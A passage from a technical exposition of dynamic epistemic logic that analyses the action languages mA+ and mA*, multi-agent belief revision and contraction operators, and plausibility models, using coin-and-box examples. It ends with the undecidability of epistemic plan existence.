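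The methods differ more when an action senses several fluents at once. In the graph version, step 4 removes a full observer's link if the worlds it connects differ on any of those fluents. The template needs a separate event for each combination of truth values, which makes 2ᵏ + 1 events for k fluents. The graph version avoids these extra events, as arrow updates did for card players.

Baral and colleagues also sketched a sensing action that may fail, written "a may determine f". The action has a fourth event, ρ, with precondition ψ, in which the full observers learn nothing. Partial observers cannot tell ρ from σ or τ. If A may fail to see the coin, B's links therefore reach four worlds, and she is unsure whether A knows which side is up. As printed, however, the definition requires the actual event to be σ or τ, so B can suspect that A failed, but A never does. Adding ρ to the possible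 actual events would fix this.

### World-changing actions

For a world-changing action, one again makes a replica, removes the worlds where the action is not executable and links oblivious agents back to the original. There is nothing to sense, so instead of step 4, one changes the fluents in each remaining copy according to the "causes" statements. If A opens the box while B watches and C is distracted, M₁ again becomes four worlds, with the box open in h′ and t′ and closed in h and t. The structure has 24 links, two more than after the peek, because A keeps her links between h′ and t′.

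The event model for this needs only σ and ε. A fluent p is true after σ if one of the conditions for causing p was true, or if p was already true and no condition for causing ¬p was true. The 2012 version had separate formulas for causing p and causing ¬p, and these conflicted for a light switch, which turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. The 2015 version combines them into one formula, which handles the switch correctly.

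Baral and colleagues use the light switch in an example about a blind agent, A, and a sighted one, B. Either can flip the switch, but only B sees the light, so they make A oblivious of the action. This works in their example because A did not know whether the light was on. But if she knew that it was off and flipped the switch herself, then as an oblivious agent she would still believe that it was off. It would be better to make her a full observer, even though she cannot see the light. The update would then apply the flip to every world she considers possible, so she would know that the light was on if she had known that it was off, and stay unsure if she had been unsure.

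### Announcements

An action a that announces φ and has the executability condition ψ can occur only if both formulas are true at the actual world. Apart from this condition, the rule is the same as for sensing, with φ in place of f. The printed definition mixes up the two formulas and omits the requirement that φ be true, although the accompanying text includes it.

In the event model for an announcement, only σ can be the actual event. The event τ is still needed for partial observers, who notice that someone is being told whether φ is true but do not hear the answer.

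In one of Baral and colleagues' examples, A and B have agreed that A will raise her hand if the coin lies heads up. The action is executable if *heads* is true and A believes it. When A raises her hand after the peek, only h′ of the four worlds h′, t′, h and t meets this condition, so the replica keeps one world, h″. A and B each have a loop at h″, and C's links lead from it to h and t. B now believes *heads*, while C still believes that nobody knows which side is up. The structure has five worlds, but h′ and t′ can't be reached from h″, so they don't affect what anyone believes there.

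A partial observer should not learn what was announced, but this example also shows that the executability condition can reveal it to her. Suppose B sees the raised hand but doesn't know the code, which should make her a partial observer. Step 2 applies to every observer, so the replica still consists of h″ alone and she comes to believe *heads*. The same thing happens whenever the executability condition implies the announced formula, as it does for shout_tail(A). To keep B ignorant, the modeller has to choose a condition that can be true whichever side is up, for example that A knows which side it is. The replica then contains copies of both h′ and t′, and B cannot tell them apart.

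### Actions that change who observes

Since observation depends on fluents, agents can influence who observes later actions. If A distracts C, looking(C) becomes false, and C will miss the next peek. If A signals to B, looking(B) becomes true, and B changes from oblivious to a partial observer of peek(A). Baral and colleagues use the same method for groups. An agent who joins X's group becomes a full observer of what X does, one who leaves it becomes oblivious, and one who follows it from a distance becomes a partial observer.

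A's plan is to distract C, signal to B, open the box and peek. In Baral and colleagues' initial state, everyone is looking at the box, so A cannot signal to B, because signal(A, B) is executable only if B is not looking. Suppose instead that B is looking elsewhere at first and that this is common belief. When one agent distracts or signals to another, both are full observers and the third agent is oblivious.

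| Action | Full observers | Partial observers | Oblivious | Worlds | Reachable from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2 | 2 |
| distract(A, C) | A, C | none | B | 4 | 4 |
| signal(A, B) | A, B | none | C | 8 | 8 |
| open(A) | A, B | none | C | 16 | 8 |
| peek(A) | A | B | C | 24 | 7 |

The first three actions are executable in every world, so each doubles the number of worlds. The box is open in only eight of the 16 worlds after the third action, so the peek adds eight copies, for a total of 24. Baral and colleagues give 32 worlds for the final state because their worked example, contrary to their rule, also copies the worlds where the box is closed.

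The final structure needs only seven worlds to represent all the agents' beliefs. One is the actual world, where A's only link is a loop. Two represent B's view, in which the box is open and A knows which side of the coin is up. Two represent C's view, in which the box is closed and nobody knows. The last two are the original worlds, which represent what B thinks C believes and what C thinks B believes. A has achieved her goal because she knows which side is up, she believes B knows that she knows, and C has noticed nothing.

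However, the update gives B a belief about C that is true but unsupported by anything B has seen. B missed the distraction, so she still believes that C is looking at the box and should expect C to have seen A open it. Instead, B believes that C thinks the box is closed. This happens because the update made C oblivious based on the actual world, then gave C an oblivious agent's links in every copied world, including those B considers possible.

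#### An accomplice who misses the distraction

The 2012 paper gives a plan for a prisoner, A, who wants to take a key without his guard, B, noticing. A also wants his friend C, a double agent in B's organisation, to know that A has the key. In the plan, C shouts that he is present, then A signals C to watch him, distracts B and takes the key. According to Baral and colleagues, it is then common belief between A and C that A has the key, while B believes that A does not have it.

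Both statements are true in the final state, but C's belief is vacuous. Only A and B observe the distraction, so C still believes that B is watching A. A can take the key only if B is not watching him, so when C sees A take it, the update removes every world that C considered possible. C then has no links left and believes everything, including that A does not have the key.

The modeller only needs to add the statement that C observes distract(A, B) if he is watching A. C then knows that B has stopped watching, keeps a link when A takes the key, and believes only that A has it. The modeller does not have to specify any links, but still has to notice that the statement is missing.

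### What each group believes afterwards

Baral and colleagues proved what each group believes after each type of action. Oblivious agents keep exactly the beliefs they had, as B did after the whisper.

For a world-changing action, the effects are true in every copied world, and all other fluents keep their values. For a sensing action, there are two results about the observers:

- it is common belief among the full observers that f has the value it actually has;
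- it is common belief among the partial observers that the full observers have a common belief about the value of f.

These results assume what Baral and colleagues call consistency preservation, which requires that no full or partial observer already has a belief about f, true or false, at any world of the structure. This is a strong condition. If A peeks a second time, for example, she already believes *heads*, so the results do not cover the action, although the rule gives the right successor.

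Both results follow from the construction without the assumption. After step 4, full observers' links never join worlds of the replica that differ on f, so every path of such links from s′ leads to a world with the actual value of f. Partial observers' links also stay within the replica. The assumption is still useful because it stops step 4 from removing all of a full observer's links when she starts out with a false belief about f. If she lost all her links, the results would be only vacuously true.

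An observer who is wrong about executability can still lose all her accessibility links. Suppose B has no belief about the coin but is wrongly sure that the box is closed. If she then watches A peek, step 2 removes all the worlds her links lead to. The double agent lost his links in the same way when he saw A take the key.

The corresponding results for announcements are that full observers have a common belief in φ, and that partial observers have a common belief that the full observers know whether φ. The assumption is weaker here. It only requires that no observer believes ¬φ at any world, so agents may already believe φ before the announcement.

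The results are compatible with B learning what the raised hand means from its executability condition, because none of them guarantees that partial observers remain ignorant.

### From mA+ to mA*

mA+ has other limits besides leaving false beliefs uncorrected. Announcements must be true, so A cannot shout "tails" when the coin lies heads up. An agent who observes an action also cannot be mistaken about who else is observing it. For example, A may peek at the coin believing that B can see it too, while B notices nothing. An event model can represent this by giving A a link to an event that B observes. mA+ cannot, because B is oblivious in the actual world and A's beliefs about B follow from that.

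Baral and colleagues published the revised language, mA*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. In their December 2019 manuscript, they had already dropped the graph operators and returned to the event models of 2012. They also added to each action the names of the agents who carry it out, so several agents can act jointly.

The main change is that if a full observer wrongly believes the opposite of what she is about to see or hear, the update first replaces her links from the actual world with a loop there. With this correction, the results about sensing and announcements no longer assume consistency preservation. The correction does not cover executability conditions, so the double agent would still end up without links.

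A new part of the theorems covers what full observers believe about oblivious agents. If a full observer believed before the action that an oblivious agent believed some formula, she still believes this afterwards. Baral and colleagues point out that this is useful for deception, because an agent who wants others to be wrong about a fluent can change it in secret. But the same theorem guarantees B's unfounded belief about C in the coin plan. Before A opened the box, B believed that C thought the box was closed, and B must still believe this afterwards even though she thinks C is looking.

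The manuscript still determines who observes an action from the actual world alone, and gives the case where A wrongly thinks B can see the coin as an example of what mA* cannot express. *A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗* solves this problem with edge-conditioned event models that need at most three events for any action. *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) also determines at each possible world who observes an action.

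In the coin plan, B's links lead to worlds where C is looking. If the update tests C's condition in those worlds, C counts as an observer there, and B comes to believe that C saw the box being opened. This belief is false, which is the correct result because B missed the distraction.

Other extensions relax the remaining restrictions. *Reasoning about Non-Deterministic Observability* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) allows for uncertainty about whether an agent observes an action, and illustrates this with a well-known story about two stockbrokers. *Recent Improvements to mA∗* (Son) lists untruthful announcements, false beliefs and second-order false beliefs among the later additions.

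## Seeing what one believed false: when removal leaves an agent without links

In M₃ the coin lies heads up. A knows this, B does not know which side is up, and C wrongly believes it lies tails up. Suppose C now looks into the box while A and B watch. The sensing rule of mA+ cuts her only link from h, the actual world, because it leads to a tails world. With no link left from h, she believes every formula, including that the coin lies heads up, that it lies tails up, and that A does not know which.

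The failure also affects what others believe about C. A's only link from h is a loop back to h, where C has no links, so A now believes that C believes everything. No later update that only copies or removes links can restore a link for C.

The reduction axiom for event models gives the exact condition. Let ⊥ be a formula that is always false, so that B_a ⊥ means that a has no links. Putting ⊥ into the axiom gives:

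[U, e]B_a ⊥ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of B_a ¬pre(f) over all f with (e, f) ∈ Q_a).

An event thus leaves agent a without links exactly when she was already sure that none of the events she would take it for could happen. C correctly takes the event to be seeing heads, but she was sure that nobody could see heads, so it leaves her without links.

### Ruling the failure out in advance

Baral and colleagues' consistency preservation condition rules out M₃, but it also rules out models where observers already have true beliefs about the coin, and those beliefs cause no problem. The sensing step only requires that, at every world, each full observer has a link to some world where the sensed fluent has the same value.

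Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model*, require this for all fluents at once. They call a structure semi-reflexive if, at every world, every agent has a link to a world where the same fluents are true. With finitely many fluents, this means no agent is wrong about the fluents, although agents may still be wrong about one another. For example, when A peeked while C was distracted, C lost her loop at the actual world but kept a link to the old heads world.

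They wanted one set of links to serve for both knowledge and belief, so they defined knowledge as true belief. A result by Halpern, Samet and Segev justifies this definition when belief satisfies KD45. Under it, after A secretly looks, A knows *heads*, while C believes, but does not know, that A is ignorant. The definition is useful to a planner only if belief still satisfies KD45 after each action in a sequence.

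Son and colleagues prove that it does if the initial structure is semi-reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, and every event model in the sequence is what they call primitive. A primitive event model has serial, transitive and Euclidean links, and its preconditions mention only fluents. In addition, whenever an agent mistakes an event σ for a different event τ, one of two things must hold:

- she also considers σ itself possible;
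- τ can always happen, and neither σ nor τ changes any fluent.

The proof also requires that the effects of events depend only on fluents. The printed definition omits this condition, but all the paper's examples satisfy it. Truthful public, private and semi-private announcements about fluents qualify, as do sensing actions and world-changing actions that everyone sees.

World-changing actions that somebody misses do not qualify, because they can leave that agent with a false belief. Suppose a coin lies in a closed box and nobody knows which side is up. A opens the box while B watches and C notices nothing, so C wrongly believes that the box is still closed. If a loudspeaker then announces that it is open, C loses all her links, even though the initial structure was S5 and nobody lied.

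Son and colleagues observe that C would not have lost all her links if she had suspected that someone might open the box, because she would have kept links to worlds where it is open. They ask whether an agent who misses a world-changing action should count as oblivious. They also note that Herzig, Lang and Marquis proved a preservation result in 2005 without this restriction, by assuming that every action can always be carried out. That assumption prevents the loss of links, but it also allows anyone to open a locked box without a key.

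### Adding a belief to one structure

If agents can hold false beliefs, they need a way to correct them. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem for single agents since 1985, when Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the AGM postulates, a list of conditions on rational belief revision. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the postulates to several agents whose beliefs are all recorded in one Kripke structure, as they are in planning programs.

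They revise a state by a formula B_a φ, where φ mentions only fluents. Agent a comes to believe φ, and nobody else learns anything. The postulates compare revision with a simpler operation, expansion, which adds a belief without giving any up. To expand (M, s) by B_a φ:

1. Keep M, and add a replica of it with a copy u′ of each world u.
2. Remove from the replica all of a's links to worlds where φ is false.
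3. Add a new actual world z with the same fluents as s.
4. For every link of a from s to a φ-world v, give a a link from z to v′.
5. For every link of another agent from s to v, give that agent a link from z to v itself.

Here is M₁, where nobody knows that the coin lies heads up, after expansion by B_A *heads*. As with the whisper, C would have the same links as B.

| World | Coin | A's links lead to | B's links lead to |
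|---|---|---|---|
| z, actual | heads | h′ | h, t |
| h′ | heads | h′ | h′, t′ |
| t′ | tails | h′ | h′, t′ |
| h | heads | h, t | h, t |
| t | tails | h, t | h, t |

A believes *heads*. B's links from z lead into the unchanged original structure, so she believes exactly what she believed before, including that A is ignorant.

However, expansion gives A the wrong beliefs about B. From h′, B's links lead to h′ and t′, and A believes *heads* at both. A therefore believes that B believes that A believes *heads*, although nobody told B anything and A used to believe the opposite. In every expansion, no link leaves the replica and all of a's links inside it lead to φ-worlds, so a takes it to be common belief that she believes φ, even though her change of mind was private.

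The whisper's event model avoids this because A correctly believes that B thinks she is ignorant. Expansion would avoid it too if the other agents' links from the replica led back to the original worlds, as oblivious agents' links do in mA+. That change would not alter any beliefs about fluents.

The postulates cannot detect the problem because they compare only first-degree beliefs, which are beliefs about fluents. Thielscher and Son set this limit because every formula is either true or false in a state, including formulas about beliefs, such as "A believes *heads*". If all the formulas true in one state are true in another, the two states agree on every formula, so "has at least the same beliefs as" would mean "has the same beliefs as". Comparing only first-degree beliefs keeps the two relations distinct, but it misses differences in beliefs about other agents' beliefs. For example, M₂,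 where B watched A look, counts as equal to the result of the whisper, where B noticed nothing.

According to Thielscher and Son, the only earlier systematic study of the postulates for several agents, by Aucher in 2010, represented beliefs by the set of all Kripke structures compatible with some formulas. Such a set can leave open what A believes, so the original postulates apply almost unchanged. However, there is no longer a single graph to update, so a planning program that stores one graph per state cannot use the method directly.

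### The postulates, and an operator that forgets everything

In the following table, "beliefs" means first-degree beliefs of all the agents, and revising by φ means revising by B_a φ.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure | The resulting beliefs include their logical consequences |
| Success | a believes φ afterwards |
| Inclusion | Revision produces no belief that expansion would not |
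| Vacuity | If a did not believe ¬φ, revision produces every belief that expansion would |
| Consistency 1 | If φ is consistent, a's beliefs are consistent afterwards |
| Consistency 2 | If φ is consistent, agents with consistent beliefs keep them consistent |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs give the same result |
| Superexpansion | Revising by φ ∧ ψ produces no belief beyond those from revising by φ and then expanding by ψ |
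| Subexpansion | It produces all of those beliefs, if revising by φ does not make a believe ¬ψ |

Closure holds automatically for anything represented by a Kripke structure. Success causes no problem here because φ mentions only fluents. Consistency needs two postulates because the formulas true in a state never contradict one another, even when an agent in that state believes a contradiction. Expansion fails Consistency 1. In M₃, C's only link from h leads to a tails world, so expanding by B_C *heads* removes that link and leaves her with none, as looking into the box did.

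The simplest operator that satisfies the whole list is full-meet revision. If agent a did not believe ¬φ, it expands the structure. If she did, it discards the structure and expands a blank one. The blank structure has one world for every combination of fluent values, and links between all the worlds for every agent.

With *heads* as the only fluent, the blank structure is M₁. Suppose C in M₃ comes to believe *heads*. The operator discards M₃ and expands M₁, so C gets her true belief. But A no longer knows which side is up, and B, who used to believe that A knew, now believes that nobody does.

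No postulate forbids this. Inclusion limits only the beliefs that agents gain, Vacuity does not apply when agent a believed ¬φ, and Consistency 2 keeps bystanders' beliefs free of contradictions but allows those beliefs to be lost. Thielscher and Son regard the operator as too drastic for practical use and offer it as proof that all the postulates can be satisfied together. It also shows that the postulates do not require the other agents to keep their beliefs, a condition that anyone modelling a private observation would want.

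### Revising more than once

In 1997, Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for sequences of revisions, and later work added a fifth, Independence. In Thielscher and Son's versions, agent a first comes to believe φ, and then agent b, who may be the same agent, comes to believe ψ.

| Postulate | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | a and b are the same agent and ψ implies φ | The result is the same as from ψ alone |
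| DP2 | a and b are the same agent and ψ contradicts φ | The result is the same as from ψ alone |
| DP3 | From ψ alone, a would believe φ | a believes φ after both |
| DP4 | From ψ alone, a would not believe ¬φ | a does not believe ¬φ after both |
| Independence | From ψ alone, a would not believe ¬φ | a believes φ after both |

Full-meet revision satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4 but fails DP2, and M₃ shows why. B has no opinion about the coin, so if she comes to believe *heads*, the operator expands the structure, and A and C keep their beliefs. If she first comes to believe *tails* and then *heads*, the second step contradicts the first, so the operator starts again from the blank structure, and A and C lose their beliefs about the coin.

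Independence fails because one agent's correction erases what another has just learned. If B comes to believe *heads* and C does so afterwards, C's revision discards the structure, including B's new belief. Revising C's beliefs alone would not have made B believe *tails*, so Independence requires B to keep her belief in *heads*.

For a single agent, Independence implies both DP3 and DP4, given the AGM postulates. For several agents, it still implies DP4 but not DP3, because an agent who starts out believing a contradiction might regain consistent beliefs when another agent's beliefs change.

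### Rewriting the worlds an agent considers possible

Product update cannot add links, but events can change fluents. Thielscher and Son's second operator therefore leaves the links in place and changes what is true in the worlds they lead to. For a revision by B_C φ, where φ is a fluent, a negated fluent or a conjunction of these, its event model has the following five events.

| Event | Precondition | Change | C's links lead to | Other agents' links lead to |
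|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | C does not believe ¬φ | none | σ_C | ε |
| σ_C | φ | none | ε | none |
| δ | C believes ¬φ | none | δ_C | ε |
| δ_C | ¬φ | φ becomes true | ε | none |
| ε | ⊤ | none | ε | ε |

The actual event is σ or δ, depending on what C believed. If she was open to φ, σ_C keeps only the φ-worlds she considered possible, as expansion does. If she believed ¬φ, δ_C takes the worlds she considered possible and makes φ true in them. Everything else in those worlds stays the same, apart from changes that background rules between fluents may force. The other agents believe that nothing has happened.

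When C in M₃ comes to believe *heads*, the product has six worlds, of which four matter.

| World | Coin | C's links lead to | A's links lead to | B's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h, δ), actual | heads | (t, δ_C) | (h, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
| (t, δ_C) | heads, formerly tails | (t, ε) | none | none |
| (h, ε) | heads | (t, ε) | (h, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
| (t, ε) | tails | (t, ε) | (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |

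C now believes *heads*, and A and B keep all their beliefs. For first-degree beliefs, this is the right answer.

C's nested beliefs are much worse. From (t, δ_C) her link leads to (t, ε), where the coin still lies tails up, so she believes *heads* but also believes that she believes tails. A and B have no links from (t, δ_C), so although the operator has removed C's own contradictory beliefs, she now believes that A and B believe everything, including contradictions.

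Both faults come from the links printed for σ_C and δ_C, and can be fixed by giving C a loop at each event and the other agents links from each event to ε. C then believes *heads*, believes that she does, and attributes consistent beliefs to A and B. In M₃, however, C believed that A knew which side was up, so she should now conclude that A knew about the heads all along. She still concludes that A is mistaken, because changing a fluent does not change what other agents believe about it. The coin now shows heads at (t, δ_C), but A's new link leads from there to (t, ε), where it shows tails.

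Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work. They prove that the five-event operator satisfies all the one-shot postulates, provided that the agents' initial beliefs are consistent. Subexpansion, however, fails in a small case. Suppose A is sure that the coin lies tails up and thinks that a lamp and a fan next door are either both on or both off. No background rule requires either belief.

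- If A revises by *heads*, both worlds she considers possible change to heads. Expanding by "the lamp is on" then leaves only the world where both are on, so she believes that the fan is on.
- If A revises by "heads, and the lamp is on" in one step, she believed this to be false in both worlds, so δ_A rewrites both. The lamp is now on in each, but the fan is on in one and off in the other, so she has no belief about it.

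Subexpansion requires the single step to produce every belief that the two steps produce. The printed proof shows that each world that remains after the two steps also appears after the single step, but the postulate also requires the converse.

The results for sequences of revisions cover single fluents and their negations. The operator satisfies DP3, and it also satisfies DP4 and Independence if a's beliefs were initially consistent. DP1 and DP2 hold only under extra conditions. For DP2, a must already believe one of the two contradictory inputs. Otherwise DP2 can fail, as in the example of the lamp and the fan. If A hears that the lamp is on, she concludes that the fan is on too. But if she first hears that the lamp is off, she keeps only the world where both are off. When she then hears that the lamp is on, she changes the lamp in that world and still believes that the fan is off.

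A third operator drops σ_C's selection of φ-worlds and always rewrites, so it needs only three events. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate, one-shot and iterated, but it fails Vacuity. If A is told that the lamp is on, the operator sets the lamp to on in both of her worlds and leaves her undecided about the fan, whereas expansion would keep only the world where both are on.

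This is how A should reason if someone had just switched the lamp on. Changing each possible world separately is update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's narrow sense, but A's case calls for revision, which requires comparing the possible worlds with one another to find which fits the new information best.

### Ranking worlds instead of removing them

Plausibility models build that comparison into the structure. Each agent has an order over worlds in place of links, and she believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds she cannot rule out. Less plausible worlds stay in the model, so an agent who sees that her belief was false can form new beliefs from the most plausible worlds that remain. *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) combines such orders with event models, and van Benthem and Smets describe the resulting family of logics.

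M₃ becomes a plausibility model if C ranks t above h and B ranks the two worlds equally. A can tell the worlds apart, so it never compares them. For each agent, if we link every world to the most plausible of the worlds the agent compares with it, we get exactly the links of M₃. The order adds only that C considers h less plausible than t but has not excluded it.

When C looks into the box and sees heads, the update rules out t for her. The best world left to her is h, so she believes *heads*. Because h is an original world that contains A's real beliefs, C also believes, correctly, that A knows about the heads. The five-event model gave the wrong result here even after its links were repaired.

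An agent's conditional beliefs given φ are her beliefs about what would be the case if φ were true, which are whatever holds in the most plausible φ-worlds. For formulas about fluents, a truthful announcement of φ turns her beliefs conditional on φ into plain beliefs. C's belief in *heads* conditional on *heads* was in the model before she looked.

#### A secret look that comes to light

Events can have an order too. Van Benthem and Smets return to the coin with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both believe that it lies heads up. Bob peeks, and Alice does not notice. For Alice, the most plausible event is that nothing happened, followed by Bob's seeing heads and then by his seeing tails. The update pairs worlds with events as usual, and Alice compares two pairs by their events first. Only if the events tie does she go by her old ranking of the worlds. In descending order of plausibility, she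 ends up with four possibilities:

1. the coin lies heads up and nobody looked;
2. the coin lies tails up and nobody looked;
3. Bob looked and saw heads, which is the actual world;
4. Bob looked and saw tails.

She believes that nobody looked. If she later finds out that Bob did, she drops possibilities 1 and 2 and believes that he saw heads. An ordinary event model would have given her links only to worlds where nobody looked, so the discovery would have left her with no links. Similarly, when A has opened the box behind C's back, C can accept the later announcement that it is open if she ranks "A opened it" below "nothing happened" without excluding it.

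#### How far to trust new information

An agent who looks into a box learns for certain what is inside, but a stranger's remark may leave room for doubt. Van Benthem and Smets distinguish hard information, which eliminates worlds, from soft information, which only reorders them. There are several ways to reorder worlds. Radical upgrade with φ puts all φ-worlds above all others and keeps the old order within each group. Conservative upgrade moves only the best φ-worlds to the top.

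Suppose A ranks three worlds from most to least plausible: tails with the lamp off, heads with the lamp on, and heads with the lamp off. The last is the actual world. Someone tells her that the coin lies heads up, and then she sees that the lamp is off.

| Policy | Order after hearing "heads" | Belief after seeing the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Radical | heads and on; heads and off; tails and off | heads |
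| Conservative | heads and on; tails and off; heads and off | tails |

Under both policies, A first comes to believe *heads*, which is true. Under the conservative policy, a further true observation then makes her believe something false. Removing links cannot do this, because an agent who believes a formula about fluents keeps believing it however many links she loses. Van Benthem and Smets call a belief "safe" if it is true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. An agent never loses a safe belief about fluents by learning true information about fluents.

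To get these abilities, the modeller has to supply an order on worlds for every agent, including the worlds that the agent is sure are not actual, and the links contain no information about how those worlds are ordered. With the priority rule, a single kind of update can represent many revision policies, but only because the modeller writes the policy into the order on events. Thielscher and Son give this as a difference from their own approach, in which they say agents have no prior policy for revising beliefs. However, their event models do contain a policy, which is the same for every agent, and the lamp and fan examples show its consequences.

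### Giving links back

Revision replaces a belief with its opposite. Sometimes an agent should only become unsure, a change that belief revision theorists call contraction. In an example from *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026), Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should stop believing that she locked it, but not start believing that she didn't.

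The priority rule cannot produce this result. Suppose C ranks t above h, and we want her to end up undecided. Under the rule, two pairs tie only if their events tie and their worlds tied before. Since h and t did not tie, no heads pair can tie with a tails pair. The most plausible pairs are then all heads or all tails, so C still has a belief about the coin. Belardinelli and Zhang prove this by a slightly different route. The limit comes from the update rule, since a plausibility model can have h and t tied. They also object that plausibility orders are transitive, which makes every agent right about what she believes. A possible counterexample is an employer who sincerely professes to believe in gender equality but favours one gender in hiring.

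Their own operator works on ordinary Kripke structures and does what every update so far in this family has been unable to do, which is to add links. A hedged announcement that φ might be false affects only the agents who believe φ. Each of them gets links to all the worlds where φ is false:

R′_a = R_a ∪ {(u, v) ∈ W × W : (M, u) ⊨ B_a φ and (M, v) ⊨ ¬φ}.

Agents who already have doubts about φ keep their links as they are, because adding more possibilities would cost them other beliefs for no reason. Writing [con φ] for this update and ∀ for "in every world of the structure", the reduction axiom for belief is:

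[con φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a [con φ]ψ ∧ (B_a φ → ∀(¬φ → [con φ]ψ))).

An agent who believed φ will believe ψ only if ψ also holds, after the update, in all the worlds she has just readmitted. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that this axiom and the accompanying axioms give a complete logic. They also extend event models in the same way to cover hedged remarks that only some agents hear.

If someone announces in M₃ that the coin may lie heads up after all, C, who believed tails at both worlds, gains the links (h, h) and (t, h) and becomes undecided. If she then looks into the box, the sensing rule cuts her links between h and t but leaves her new loop at h. She now believes *heads* and believes that A does too. This follows the Levi identity, a standard recipe for revision that weakens the contrary belief before adding the new one. The two steps together give the same answer as the plausibility order without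 needing one.

It also has drawbacks. A believed tails at t too, so the announcement also adds a link for her from t to h. Her links from t now lead to both worlds, while her only link from h leads back to h. Her links are therefore no longer Euclidean, and at t she fails to believe *heads* without believing that she fails to. Belardinelli and Zhang impose no conditions on links, so their logic allows this, but the updated model is unsuitable for anyone who needs KD45.

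Contraction can also remove unrelated beliefs, since it readmits every world where φ is false and not only the most plausible ones. If C was sure that the lamp was on, and the structure contains a heads world where it is off, she comes to doubt the lamp as well as the coin. Looking at the coin does not restore her belief about the lamp. The correction in mA* can instead add unrelated beliefs, since it gives a mistaken observer a loop at the actual world and no other link. If C had no idea whether the lamp was on, she would find out by looking at the coin.

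Finally, contraction depends on worlds that don't affect the truth of any belief formula. Suppose the coin lies tails up and each agent's only link from t is a loop. If h is still in the structure, a hedged announcement can make the agents unsure, even though no link from t leads to h. If h is gone, there is no world to readmit and they go on believing tails. The two states are bisimilar. Discarding unreachable worlds between updates is safe with every operator that only removes or copies, but a program that does this would discard the worlds that contraction needs.

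## Whether any sequence of updates reaches a goal: the plan existence problem

In arrow update synthesis, one can construct any update that achieves the goal, whereas a planner must choose from a fixed list of actions but can carry out several in sequence. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, were among the first to treat this kind of planning as a search through Kripke structures, using the product update to generate each new state.

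A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal formula, and a finite set of actions, each given as an event model. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, each possible after the ones before it, that ends in a state where the goal is true.

Suppose only A and C are in the room, the coin lies heads up, and neither knows it. The available actions are to whisper *heads* to A, to whisper it to C, and to announce it over the loudspeaker. If the goal is that A knows the coin lies heads up and C does not know that A knows (B_A *heads* ∧ ¬B_C B_A *heads*), whispering to A is enough. Aucher and Bolander use a harder goal in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), that both agents know the fact and neither knows that the other does. Whispering to A and then to C achieves it, and the resulting Kripke structure has five worlds.

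| World | A's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, both heard (actual) | only A heard | only C heard |
| Heads, only A heard | itself | neither heard, heads or tails |
| Heads, only C heard | neither heard, heads or tails | itself |
| Heads, neither heard | neither heard, heads or tails | neither heard, heads or tails |
| Tails, neither heard | neither heard, heads or tails | neither heard, heads or tails |

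The plan existence problem asks whether a given task has a plan. A program can try all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. This search finds a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, because the failure of shorter plans doesn't prove that a longer one would fail too. A class of tasks is decidable if some program stops with the right answer for every task in the class.

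### Why the search may never end

In classical planning, a state only specifies which fluents are true, so n fluents give at most 2ⁿ states. There can be many states even when a short plan exists. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* gives an example in which n parcels may each be at home or at the post office. This gives at least 2ⁿ states, but a plan for fetching the parcels needs only a number of steps proportional to n. Because the number of states is finite, a program can still stop once it has seen every state it can reach.

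The same is true for one agent whose links are S5. Any two worlds in her cluster with the same fluent values are bisimilar, so merging them leaves at most one world for each combination of values. A state then depends only on which combinations she considers possible and which one is actual. There are 4 states for one fluent, 32 for two and 1,024 for three. Bolander and Andersen use this to prove that single-agent planning is decidable.

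With two agents, the states can keep growing. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, illustrate this with two generals, A and B, who want to attack at the same time from separate camps. A has decided to attack at dawn (the fluent *dawn*), but B does not know this. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any trip. Sending him from A to B has two possible events, his arrival and his capture. B can tell these events apart, but A cannot. The roles are reversed on the way back.

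At first there are two worlds, one where A has decided to attack and one where he has not, and B cannot tell them apart. After the first trip, there is a chain of three worlds:

1. the actual world, where the messenger arrived;
2. a world where A decided to attack but the enemy captured the messenger;
3. a world where A never decided to attack.

A's links join the first two worlds, and B's links join the last two. Each successful trip adds a world at the front of the chain, so after n trips there are n + 2 worlds. The world where *dawn* is false is one link further away each time. Any two states in the sequence therefore differ on some formula with enough nested beliefs, so no state is bisimilar to an earlier one. Two trips are enough for A to know that B knows about the attack. But common knowledge of the attack is impossible, because some path always leads to the last world. A program that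 tried longer and longer plans to achieve it would never stop.

### Simulating a computer with a chain of worlds

A chain like this can also store a computer's memory, which Bolander and Andersen use to prove that planning for several agents is undecidable. Their proof translates every Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a planning task that has a plan if and only if the machine eventually stops. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it stops, so none can decide for every planning task whether it has a plan.

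A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine's rules specify what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol the head reads.

1. **Memory.** Each tape cell in use becomes a world, with a fluent for the symbol in it. The links between neighbouring cells belong alternately to A and B. If they all belonged to A, the S5 conditions would link every cell to every other, and the order of the cells would be lost.
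2. **Head.** The world for the current cell has a fluent for the machine state and a marker that shows whether A's or B's links lead to the next cell on the right.
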